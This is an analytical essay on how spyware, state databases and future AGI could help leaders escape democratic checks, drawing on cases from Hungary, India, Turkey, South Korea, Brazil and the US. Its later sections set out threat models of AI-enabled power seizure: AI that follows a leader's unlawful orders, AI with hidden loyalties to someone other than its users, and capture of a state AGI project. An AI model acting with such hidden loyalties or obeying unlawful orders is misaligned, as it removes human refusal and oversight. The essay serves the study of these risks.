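In July 2021 an international group of journalists revealed that the targets of spyware in Hungary included reporters, media owners, lawyers and opposition politicians. The Hungarian authorities that investigated found nothing unlawful. The data protection authority reported no violation (Daily News Hungary's *Spyware scandal*), and its full findings are sealed until the end of 2050 (VSquare). Prosecutors closed their case in June 2022, having checked whether the surveillance met the legal requirements but not which software the intelligence services used (Hungarian Politics' *Public prosecutor* (2022)).

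Parliament's committee had an opposition chair, Zoltán Sas, but the government held four of its six seats. According to the European Parliament's *Mission report following the mission to Hungary* (2023), Sas told visiting MEPs that the committee's two opposition members had concluded that the services obeyed the law. The two then asked for an inquiry in which they could question the agents themselves, but the majority voted it down. The official findings of legality may well be correct, but spying on a journalist can be both lawful and political when a minister can approve surveillance by citing national security.

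bne IntelliNews' *Orban-gate scandal reveals Hungarian intelligence derailed probe into operation against opposition Tisza* reports that Orbán moved oversight of the intelligence agencies from the interior minister to his own cabinet office after the 2022 election. In July 2025 police raided two IT specialists linked to the opposition party Tisza, after an anonymous tip that they planned to film children. Direkt36's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* found that before the tip reached the right department, the domestic intelligence agency had already pressed the police to act.

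Police found no such images, but they found messages in which a stranger calling himself Henry tried to recruit the younger man to help take over Tisza's computer systems and disable them before the election. They investigated the two specialists over a camera hidden in a belt, but did not try to identify Henry.

Nobody has established who Henry worked for. One anonymous source told Átlátszó (2026) that a private team around a former intelligence officer was running Pegasus and a similar product, Candiru. Átlátszó also found that counterintelligence had noticed the older specialist long before Tisza existed, because he had looked into distributing military-grade equipment. The agency may therefore have had a legitimate reason to watch him.

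Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in April 2026, says a review of the secret services has found systematic abuse. On 4 December he announced 40 cases that could have legal consequences, according to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026). The possible targets include journalists and politicians. The report is still classified, and Magyar gains politically from the accusation. Antipov (2026), in *Шпионы против своих. Мадьяр обвинил правительство Орбана в слежке и шантаже*, points out that no one has confirmed which tools the services used in these cases.

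### Pegasus in India

In India a senior civil servant, usually the home secretary, approves the interception of communications, and a committee of other civil servants reviews the orders. No judge takes part. *The New York Times* reported in January 2022 that India had bought the spyware Pegasus in 2017 as part of a large arms deal with Israel. The government has never confirmed or denied the purchase.

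The list of phone numbers that journalists obtained in 2021 had about 300 verified Indian numbers, including ones used by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi; Prashant Kishor, a strategist then working against the BJP; and Ashwini Vaishnaw, who had just become Modi's IT minister. A number's presence on the list shows possible interest in a person but doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone. Amnesty International's laboratory did, however, find traces of Pegasus spyware on Kishor's phone.

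Parliament achieved very little. When its IT committee met to question officials, BJP members came but refused to sign the attendance register, so the meeting lacked a quorum.

In October 2021, India's Supreme Court appointed three technical experts, supervised by a retired judge, and said the government could not avoid scrutiny just by invoking national security. The experts examined 29 phones and reported in August 2022 that five contained malware, but they had no conclusive evidence that it was Pegasus. According to the chief justice, the government had not cooperated. The Court kept the report sealed and didn't force the government to say whether it had bought the software. In April 2025, the judges remarked that there was nothing wrong with a country having spyware and that the question was whom it was used against, which the public still didn't know almost four years after the revelations.

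### Aadhaar

Narendra Modi's government inherited India's identity system, Aadhaar, from Manmohan Singh's Congress-led government. In 2009, Singh's government set up the agency that runs Aadhaar, aiming to reduce fraud in welfare payments by giving every resident a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Enrolment was voluntary and not based on any law. In 2011, a parliamentary committee led by a politician from Modi's party, the BJP, rejected the government's bill to give the system a legal basis, partly over privacy. Modi also criticised the project while campaigning in 2014.

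In office, Narendra Modi expanded Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system. His government passed the Aadhaar law in 2016 and then required an Aadhaar number for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones. In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy. A year later it upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one for welfare and taxes, but struck down the requirements for bank accounts and phones and barred private companies from demanding the number. In 2019 parliament let banks and phone companies use it again with the customer's consent.

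Aadhaar thus clearly expanded beyond its original purpose under a later government, but the evidence that anyone used it against opponents is much weaker. In 2015 election officials started matching voter rolls to Aadhaar numbers, until a Supreme Court order halted the work. Many voters in the state of Telangana found their names missing in 2018, and critics blamed the matching, though names also drop off rolls for other reasons. In 2021 the Madras High Court took seriously a complaint that the BJP had sent campaign messages only to phones linked to Aadhaar. The party denied misusing the data.

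Aadhaar has also made it easier for poor people to stay registered to vote. During the disputed revision of Bihar's voter rolls in 2025, India's Supreme Court told the Election Commission to accept it as proof of identity.

### ByLock in Turkey

Turkey's case involved far more people. ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from 2014. Turkey's intelligence agency obtained data from the app's server by methods it hasn't disclosed, and concluded that followers of Fethullah Gülen had built the app for their own use. The agency gave the data to prosecutors after the coup attempt of July 2016, and a judge authorised prosecutors to examine it that December.

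Turkish authorities identified about 100,000 users of the messaging app ByLock. In 2017 Turkey's Court of Cassation held that only Gülen's network had used the app, so using it could be enough to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation. Late that year prosecutors admitted that 11,480 people had been wrongly listed as users, because other apps had secretly connected their phones to ByLock's server. Some had already lost their jobs or gone to prison.

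Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, received a sentence of six years and three months in 2017. The courts relied mainly on ByLock, and also counted his account at a Gülen-linked bank and his membership of a legal trade union. In September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him on three points:

- **No punishment without law (11 votes to 6).** The offence requires knowledge and intent, but Turkish courts had in effect presumed both from the use of an app.
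- **Fair trial (16 to 1).** Yalçınkaya could not properly challenge the data, partly because the courts never gave him the raw material or explained why he could not have it.
- **Freedom of association (unanimous).** The courts had used his membership of a lawful union and an association as evidence of terrorism.

About 8,500 similar cases were pending at the European Court of Human Rights, so the court told Turkey to fix the general problem. A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024, convicted him again and gave him the same sentence. In July 2025 the European court found that Turkey had violated the rights of 239 more people to a fair trial and to protection from punishment without law.

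Some ByLock users probably belonged to a secret organisation, but the data let prosecutors treat a long list of people as suspects without first showing what each had done. The outside court ruled against the conviction six years after it was made, and the Turkish courts did not accept the ruling.

### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

The best-known American case shows that a surveillance tool can pass from one president to the next, and that a democracy can stop its misuse. In 1936 Franklin D. Roosevelt asked the FBI to gather intelligence on fascists and communists. In 1956 the bureau started COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes to disrupt domestic groups, beginning with the Communist Party. In the 1960s it added the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War.

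FBI agents carried out 2,370 bureau-approved actions under COINTELPRO, a programme that no statute authorised and no court reviewed. They sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and spread false rumours that activists were informers. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King recordings from hotel rooms with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

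The FBI's COINTELPRO programme lasted 15 years and ended because of a burglary. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, shut the programme down the next month. A Senate committee under Frank Church began a full investigation in 1975. It had access to secret files and faced a president weakened by Watergate. The committee found that every administration from Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had allowed agencies to handle political intelligence, and sometimes encouraged it. The tax authority, for example, had opened files on more than 11,000 people and groups, largely because of their politics.

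In the reforms that followed, the attorney general issued guidelines in 1976 that tied domestic investigations to evidence of crime, both chambers of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and a 1978 law required a special court to approve national security wiretaps inside the country. These limits have lasted in part. Later attorneys general loosened the guidelines without needing Congress's approval. A court opinion released in 2023 found that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times, including for racial justice protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Those searches were a serious failure, but they were revealed through the court and reporting duties that the reforms had created.

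### Pooling federal data since 2025

Some reforms of that period dealt with data. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share personal records, and a 1976 law made tax returns confidential after Nixon had tried to use them against his enemies. Information that people gave one agency was supposed to stay there unless the law allowed an exception.

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and open their unclassified records to officials he designated. He said the aim was to find waste and fraud, and American auditors have long complained that agencies can't check each other's data. Much of the access went to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at first. Unions and other groups sued agency by agency.

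A federal judge in Maryland blocked DOGE from accessing personal Social Security records that cover nearly every American. The Supreme Court lifted the block in June 2025, over three dissents, while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the courts and disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server. It also disclosed that one of them had signed a "voter data agreement" with a group that wanted to overturn election results. The Social Security Administration said it had no evidence that the group received any data.

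Immigration officials asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In November 2025 a judge found that the sharing was probably illegal and halted it.

Another judge stopped immigration officials from using data on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, in 20 states that had sued. In December 2025 he allowed the officials to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical records.

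The US government rebuilt SAVE, a database for checking immigration status, so that states could check whole voter lists against Social Security records. By early 2026 officials had checked almost 50 million registrations and referred about 10,000 of them (0.02 percent) for investigation as possible non-citizens. Some of those flagged were citizens. Judges in California and Oregon dismissed the Justice Department's lawsuits seeking those states' full voter lists.

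Most of this data affected immigrants and voters in general, not particular opponents. The known case closest to using records to attack opponents involves Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that oversees the two largest mortgage finance companies. In 2025 he accused Letitia James, Lisa Cook and two Democratic members of Congress of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. All four deny it. Pulte says he acts on evidence regardless of whom it concerns, but his best-known targets were all people Trump had attacked or wanted to remove. Congress's auditor opened an investigation into his conduct.

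The use of US federal records is the clearest recent example of a government reusing data its predecessors collected. Privacy laws made this harder by giving people grounds to sue and judges grounds to intervene. The laws were least effective when the Supreme Court allowed access before deciding whether it was legal, because officials can copy a database in the meantime and a later ruling may not undo the copying.

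### Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion essay in a Georgetown University journal, argues that governments have for decades had the data to investigate dissidents, and that AI lets them do so at scale. The essay offers no measurements, but economists have produced some for China.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Police bought more of the technology after protests in their area. The paper used changes in the weather to test whether the technology worked, because places that expect trouble buy more equipment, which makes a direct comparison of protest levels misleading. People protest more in good weather, which has nothing to do with police budgets. Good weather raised protest less where police had already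 bought more AI, so the technology seems to have suppressed unrest.

This is good evidence about China, where police can detain a protester without much fear of courts, newspapers or elections. In a democracy, police may identify the same protester on camera and take no action. The result could apply to democracies as those checks on the police weaken, but nobody has shown at what point.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest, and that their institutions tended to get worse around the same time. This is a correlation, and the purchases could be a symptom of backsliding rather than a cause, since a leader who is already dismantling checks on their power has an obvious reason to buy surveillance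 technology.

Whether a country has AI surveillance technology is a poor guide to its regime type. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found it in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies, probably because rich countries can afford more of it. These figures cover only possession of the technology, not how much each government used it or against whom.

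### Why didn't these tools keep Orbán in power?

Spyware has a similar record in Europe. Telex's *Judit Varga's talk about the dollar-funded left is ridiculous and shameful* (2023) reports that NSO told the European Parliament it had sold Pegasus to agencies in 14 EU countries, and that a parliamentary report named four where civilians had been spied on. That is a high rate of reported abuse, and the true rate could be higher because spyware is hard to detect, but most of the 14 countries have not become autocracies.

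In Spain, one of the four, the intelligence service used Pegasus on 18 people linked to Catalan independence, with a judge's permission. The government dismissed the head of the service in 2022 as the scandal grew, and Spain remained a democracy. The case suggests that requiring a judge's approval, which critics wanted in Hungary, doesn't prevent every politically sensitive use.

Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's 2026 election even though he had Pegasus spyware, a friendly press, and intelligence services that answered to his office. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, several investigative news outlets survived his 16 years in power and new ones started, although the state had hacked some of their reporters' phones.

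One likely reason is that Hungary's spyware could follow only dozens of phones at once, while an election involves millions of people. Learning a rival's plans also doesn't make voters less angry about corruption or public services. Tisza's staff noticed many of the attempts to break into their systems and say they stopped them. The high cost and small scale of these tools provided protection that might not exist with AGI.

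Orbán's defeat is also only one case, and his government did not imprison its main opponents. Erdoğan's government did, and he is still in power. Data from the messaging app ByLock helped his government jail thousands of people, but only because Turkish courts accepted having the app on a phone as proof of terrorism.

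## What could AGI do for a leader that earlier tools could not?

AGI could do the work of the officials, prosecutors and soldiers on whom every leader now depends. Spyware and databases made those people more effective, but people still had to read the messages, bring the charges and make the arrests, and they could refuse or stall. Since 2020, presidents of the United States, Brazil and South Korea have each tried to override an election or a parliament, and each time some of the people they needed refused.

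### Three presidents who needed other people's help

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members vote to end it, so Yoon had to prevent that vote. His troops' helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that his refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They arrived at 11:40 p.m., and the Assembly voted to end martial law at 1:02 a.m.

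Another colonel, who had orders to remove lawmakers from the building, told his troops to stop before a bridge and wait. All seven lawyers in the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers.

Other people obeyed Yoon. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to the Assembly, though he did not hunt down the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he received. The Constitutional Court later removed him for carrying out orders he knew were unlawful, according to Newsday. Soldiers had also obeyed that October, when Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon was convicted for that (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

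Yoon's plan had other weaknesses. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the Assembly's entrances. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison, a ruling he has appealed. It found that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force (Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952, so the vote alone did not guarantee that Yoon's plan would fail.

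In the United States, Donald Trump needed officials to change the result of the 2020 election. On 2 January 2021 he asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin there. Raffensperger declined, and the next day Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general, because Clark was willing to tell Georgia that the Justice Department had serious concerns about its vote. The department's other leaders threatened to resign together, and Trump dropped the idea. On 6 January Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes, even as Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol.

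After losing Brazil's October 2022 election, Jair Bolsonaro showed the heads of the armed forces a draft decree for a state of emergency. Lawfare reports that the army and air force commanders refused to cooperate, while the navy's commander backed him. In January 2023, a week after the new president took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings, and the army did not join them. The Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison in 2025. *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a new law may shorten his term.

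The Brazilian army deserves only limited credit. Verfassungsblog's *Bolsonaro's Conviction* (2025) notes that the two commanders who refused to join the plot did nothing to stop it, and that 24 of the 34 people indicted were military. The army had also let Bolsonaro's supporters camp outside its headquarters for weeks. Still, Bolsonaro needed the commanders to act, and two of the three would not.

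### How AI could take away the power to refuse

A leader whose order is refused can look for someone more willing. In September 2025 the federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia left under pressure after his office found too little evidence to charge Letitia James, New York's attorney general. His successor charged her and James Comey within three weeks. But replacing people takes time, and few are both highly skilled and willing to break the law for a leader. After its purge of the courts in 2016, Turkey had to find thousands of new judges and prosecutors.

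AI could give a leader skill and obedience together, through a chain of five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of officials, investigators or soldiers.
2. The government gives it that work, probably for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed or competition with a foreign army.
3. The AI follows the leader's orders even when they break the law.
4. Too few people remain in the process to block an unlawful order or tell anyone about it.
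5. Nobody outside the leader's control has AI good enough to expose or resist what the leader is doing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of this danger. One of its three risk factors, singular loyalty, matches the third step of the chain. It means that an AI workforce obeys one leader or a small group above everything else.

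A leader could gain robot soldiers that might obey his illegal orders, even if nobody had planned a coup. In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a dangerous rivalry with another country. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so it seems natural for the robots to obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the army puts them into service anyway.

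AI could also have hidden loyalties, meaning that it secretly serves someone other than the institution using it.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design than anyone else. Forethought expects fewer people to have access as AI becomes more dangerous, because governments and companies will have good reasons to restrict it. AI may also replace the researchers who now work with the newest models, leaving only senior leaders with full access. If AI matched the human brain's efficiency by 2030, a company could run millions or even billions of copies, so these few people could have more skilled labour than any government employs today.

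A leader could gain a lot by automating only part of the state. Suppose an unlawful plan needs 50 people, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If AI replaces 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. The real odds would differ because people copy each other's decisions and a single refusal often delays a plan rather than stopping it, as it did in Seoul. But a plan that needs fewer people would still give fewer of them the chance to refuse.

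Copies of a single AI model would mostly respond to the same order in the same way. The model could therefore be a stronger check on a leader than any army has been if it reliably refused unlawful orders, but it would be no check at all if it reliably obeyed them.

Disobedient soldiers have also harmed democracies by attempting coups against elected governments, as part of Turkey's army did in 2016. An automated army that followed lawful orders could make such coups harder, which is a benefit of obedient AI when the elected leader respects the law.

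### The gradual route

Forethought also describes a slower route that may not require robot soldiers, in which AI helps a sitting leader win one ordinary political contest after another.

In one fictional example, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and reserves the best systems for himself. These systems help his party win landslide elections, monitor the public and find grounds to prosecute opponents. His government then carries out a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power, and he uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Eventually he is strong enough to dissolve the legislature.

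This combines several uses of AI, some of which would probably help much more than others. Legal strategy may be among the least important. AI could search for loopholes and draft hundreds of laws or decrees, but Orbán already had plenty of capable lawyers. His two-thirds majority mattered much more, and AI can't cast votes in parliament. A leader who relies on existing powers, like Modi or Trump, might gain more from a system that could search every old statute for something useful.

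AGI could expand selective prosecution, which currently takes a lot of labour. Even India's Enforcement Directorate brought fewer than 20 cases a year against politicians. AGI could cross-check every opposition candidate's tax returns, company records and messages, looking for any offence. The evidence might be genuine, which would make the political motive harder to prove.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier describe a related possibility, "perfect enforcement", in which the state enforces a law every time someone breaks it. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't do this. For example, human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police rarely care. When Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same, the American regulator could see every instance, and Tesla had to recall the software in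 2022. If perfect enforcement applied equally to everyone, it would at least put pressure on legislators to repeal bad laws. But a leader bent on keeping power could use AI to find everyone's offences and punish only opponents.

Courts would still limit AI-assisted prosecutions in some countries. After a judge dismissed the charges against Letitia James, the Justice Department asked two grand juries, which are made up of ordinary citizens, to charge her again, and both declined. AI could prepare a better case, but it couldn't replace the jurors without a change in the law. The limit is weaker where someone under investigation can be jailed for months before a trial, as in India.

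Monitoring depends on labour too, because someone has to go through what the spyware collects. AI that could read millions of conversations and identify likely organisers would remove much of the need for this labour, though someone would still have to obtain the messages and decide what to do about them.

### Can AI win elections by persuasion?

Experiments show that conversations with AI can change political opinions, but not that they can produce landslides. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) describes experiments in which voters talked to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier research had found for video advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada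 and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive versions tended to make more false claims.

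These effects are large by the standards of political campaigning. However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most voters might avoid one that promoted the government. Campaigns on both sides can use these models, so some of the effects would cancel out. A leader with exclusive access to the best system would face less competition, but no experiment has tested that situation in a real election. Orbán's defeat suggests that control of information does not guarantee victory. The models in these experiments were more than a year old by the end of 2026, so current ones may be more persuasive.

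### How the gradual route differs from a sudden seizure

A sudden seizure of power needs force or a credible threat of it. For AI to replace soldiers, it would have to control weapons and robots, though not necessarily a whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it. A coup attempt is plainly illegal and happens at a definite moment, so citizens and officials know they have to choose a side.

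The gradual route needs mostly office work, which AI can do sooner than it can replace infantry. Each step may be legal or arguably legal, so there may be no single moment when an officer can refuse an order. The gradual route also takes longer, which gives voters and courts more chances to stop it, though those chances shrink if each step helps the leader win the next election or weaken the next court. A leader can also combine the two routes, because gradually removing the checks on the army would make a sudden seizure of power easier.

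### If the state no longer needs people's labour and taxes

These routes all involve a leader who wants to escape democratic limits, but democracy could also erode more slowly, for economic reasons, without such a leader. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers shared power with ordinary people and finds that they often did so because they needed something in return.

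Governments that fought large wars needed willing soldiers and higher taxes. Many European countries extended the vote around major wars, partly to compensate people for both. Industrial economies needed educated workers, who could bargain for more rights. Falling inequality may also have made the rich less afraid of democracy, because poorer voters had less reason to demand heavy redistribution. Von Knebel thinks that fear of an armed uprising was probably not the main reason for democratization.

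AI could weaken several of these incentives at once. Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, and AI workers would reduce the bargaining power of human ones. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI, inequality would rise and the rich would have more to lose from democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that a state's dependence on its citizens may do more than elections to keep it responsive to them.

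AGI could make a government much less dependent on its citizens for revenue. In 2024, about 84 percent of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on people's pay. If AI did most of the work, the government might instead raise much of its money from a few AI companies. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Their governments can pay for services and security without collecting much from citizens, and many of them are autocracies.

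The simple version of this argument has good counterexamples. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and remained a democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when fewer than one in five people could read, so demand for educated workers can't explain that decision. Most pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor fight, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote.

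Political rights can therefore outlast the needs that helped create them. But Norway still depends on its workers, and the United States still needs volunteers for its army. No modern democracy's government has been able to do without most people's labour, taxes and military service all at once. Von Knebel also acknowledges that the historical evidence is thin, because modern democracy is young and many causes changed together.

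*Liberalism Forever* (2026) considers a standard argument for democracy, that it lowers the risk of revolution by committing rulers to share power. If AI makes a revolution nearly impossible, rulers have less reason to keep sharing power. This process would probably take decades, so it matters more for how long a state AGI project remains safe than for whether the next president could misuse it.

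### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that a weaker state isn't always safer. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. If the state becomes too powerful, it dominates society (the "despotic Leviathan"), and if it becomes too weak, it can't keep order or protect anyone's rights (the "absent Leviathan").

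Technology can shift power towards either the state or society. Factory work brought large numbers of people together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. AGI could help the state by making surveillance and enforcement cheap, but it could also help citizens and companies hide what they do through complicated financial structures, false identities or the volume of activity by billions of AI agents. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes this as an arms race over how much of society the government can see.

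The corridor theory is little help for prediction, because it allows AGI to push a country in either direction without indicating which is more likely. It is also hard to measure where a country stands. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to score countries' histories and placed the United States inside the corridor, leaning slightly more towards the state than Britain does. Those models may well have learned Acemoglu and Robinson's conclusions from their training data, so the result is weak independent support for the theory.

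### How much of the chain exists in late 2026?

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its risk factors required AI far more capable than the systems of the time. AI has improved quickly since then, and the best systems could probably automate much of the legal analysis and investigation that the gradual route needs. They can't yet replace soldiers or the police officers who make arrests. The US armed forces still have about 1.3 million people on active duty.

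Governments have used AI more modestly than these abilities might suggest. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes an American inventory of more than 1,000 federal uses of AI. Most produced or sorted data or helped officials decide, and none involved agents that could carry out varied and complex tasks on their own. That inventory is now out of date, and there is no good measure of how much official work AI does today. Still, the second step of the chain, in which the government hands whole jobs to AI, seems to be at an early stage.

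Keeping a person formally in charge may not preserve much of the check that human refusal provides. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to its sources, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The army denied that the system chose targets and said analysts had to check each one independently. If the report is accurate, officers could still refuse a strike but had too little time or information to judge when they should.

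### Would rivals and watchdogs have AI too?

For now, no president has exclusive access to the best AI. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of difficult science questions. The same three companies have the strongest public models in late 2026, and anyone can download models that are some months behind. An opposition party can therefore use systems nearly as good as those available to most officials.

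A government could come to have much stronger AI than the public. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. If AI begins to do most AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability. A government that merged the leading projects would also remove the competition that now pushes companies to sell their best systems widely. Even equal access to a model wouldn't mean equal power, because a president might be able to run a million copies while a newspaper could afford a hundred.

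AI could still do a lot for the people who check a leader's power. Journalists could search years of public contracts for signs of corruption, or notice sooner that nearly all the politicians under investigation belong to the opposition. Opposition parties could defend themselves better against attacks like those on Tisza's computers. Courts could read evidence and draft rulings faster, though both sides would still need time to respond.

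These uses help people discover and explain abuses but do less to stop them, because the executive controls the police, the prisons and most of the confidential data. For example, better AI would not have made Turkey's other courts obey the Constitutional Court's order to release Can Atalay.

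## How could a leader capture a state AGI project, and what could stop it?

A president would command most of a state-run AGI project from the start. To capture it, the president would mainly need to remove the people and rules that could still block an order. Presidents have ordinary legal powers they could use to do this, covering staff, clearances, secrecy, money, emergencies and the AI's instructions. Each power has a matching safeguard. Most of these safeguards would hinder a leader who breaks the law, but few would stop one with enough votes in the legislature to change it.

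### What "The Project" would look like

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a state AGI project in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be in charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as a joint venture with cloud providers and the Pentagon, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By early December 2026, the government had not set up such a project. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts with dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

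Aschenbrenner argues that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should hold military power. He writes that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He wants government control whichever party is in office.

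This argument relies partly on people who can refuse orders, yet in the same chapter Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI agents to end up running the economy and the armed forces. The project would therefore weaken one of the checks meant to make it safe. Aschenbrenner does want new checks, such as Senate confirmation of the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

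In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that control of AI would be worth more to a president than control of an ordinary agency. He thinks practical limits have restrained presidents more than the constitution has. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. An AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, and could even supply a presidential "opinion" on wetland permits. In 2025 the cost-cutting team DOGE used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, which Rozenshtein treats as an early step in this direction.

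### Two precedents

The Turkey Wealth Fund shows how easily a leader can take over something the state already owns. Parliament created the fund in August 2016, a month after the coup attempt, to hold state assets and finance large investments. In early 2017 the cabinet gave the fund the state's shares in Turkish Airlines, two large banks, the stock exchange and the national oil and gas companies. In September 2018 Erdoğan replaced the fund's board and made himself chairman, with his son-in-law, the finance minister, as his deputy.

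The law exempted the fund from the Court of Accounts, which audits public spending on parliament's behalf. A private firm audits the fund instead, state auditors chosen by the executive review that audit, and a parliamentary committee receives the result. The fund took control of Turkcell, the largest mobile operator, in 2020 and bought 55 percent of Türk Telekom in 2022. The deals had business reasons, since the Turkcell one ended a years-long shareholder dispute. But they gave a fund chaired by the president control of two of Turkey's three mobile networks, without him ever having to give an illegal order.

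Trump did something similar on a much smaller scale in February 2025. He removed trustees of the Kennedy Center, a national arts centre in Washington, and the new board elected him chairman.

Supporters of state control prefer to compare AGI with nuclear weapons. American presidents have had them since 1945, and none has used them to stay in power. Aschenbrenner points out that the US armed forces could already kill almost every civilian in the country, and that nobody thinks private companies should therefore have their own nuclear arsenals.

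The controls on nuclear weapons do little to restrain a president, however. Launching one takes at least two officers, and many weapons have electronic locks that open only with a code. These measures stop thieves and rogue officers, but a president can order a strike without anyone's consent. The main remaining check is that officers must refuse an illegal order. In 1974, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, although no law gave him a veto.

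Presidents have also had little to gain at home from nuclear weapons, which can't be used to win an election or read an opponent's messages, and which nobody can use in secret. Tax offices, prosecutors' offices and intelligence agencies would use AGI every day, and an improper request could look much like a proper one. The nuclear record is good evidence that a state can keep a dangerous weapon away from thieves and rogue officers, but we can learn little from it about whether presidents would misuse a politically useful tool.

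### Appointments and the Federal Reserve model

The most important power is probably the power to choose and dismiss the people who run the project. The usual safeguard is an independent board, and the Federal Reserve is the obvious American model. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a seat normally opens every two years. If nobody leaves early, a one-term president fills two of the seven seats and a two-term president fills four. A leader who lasted 16 years, as Orbán did, would fill them all. The Fed also doesn't depend on Congress for its budget.

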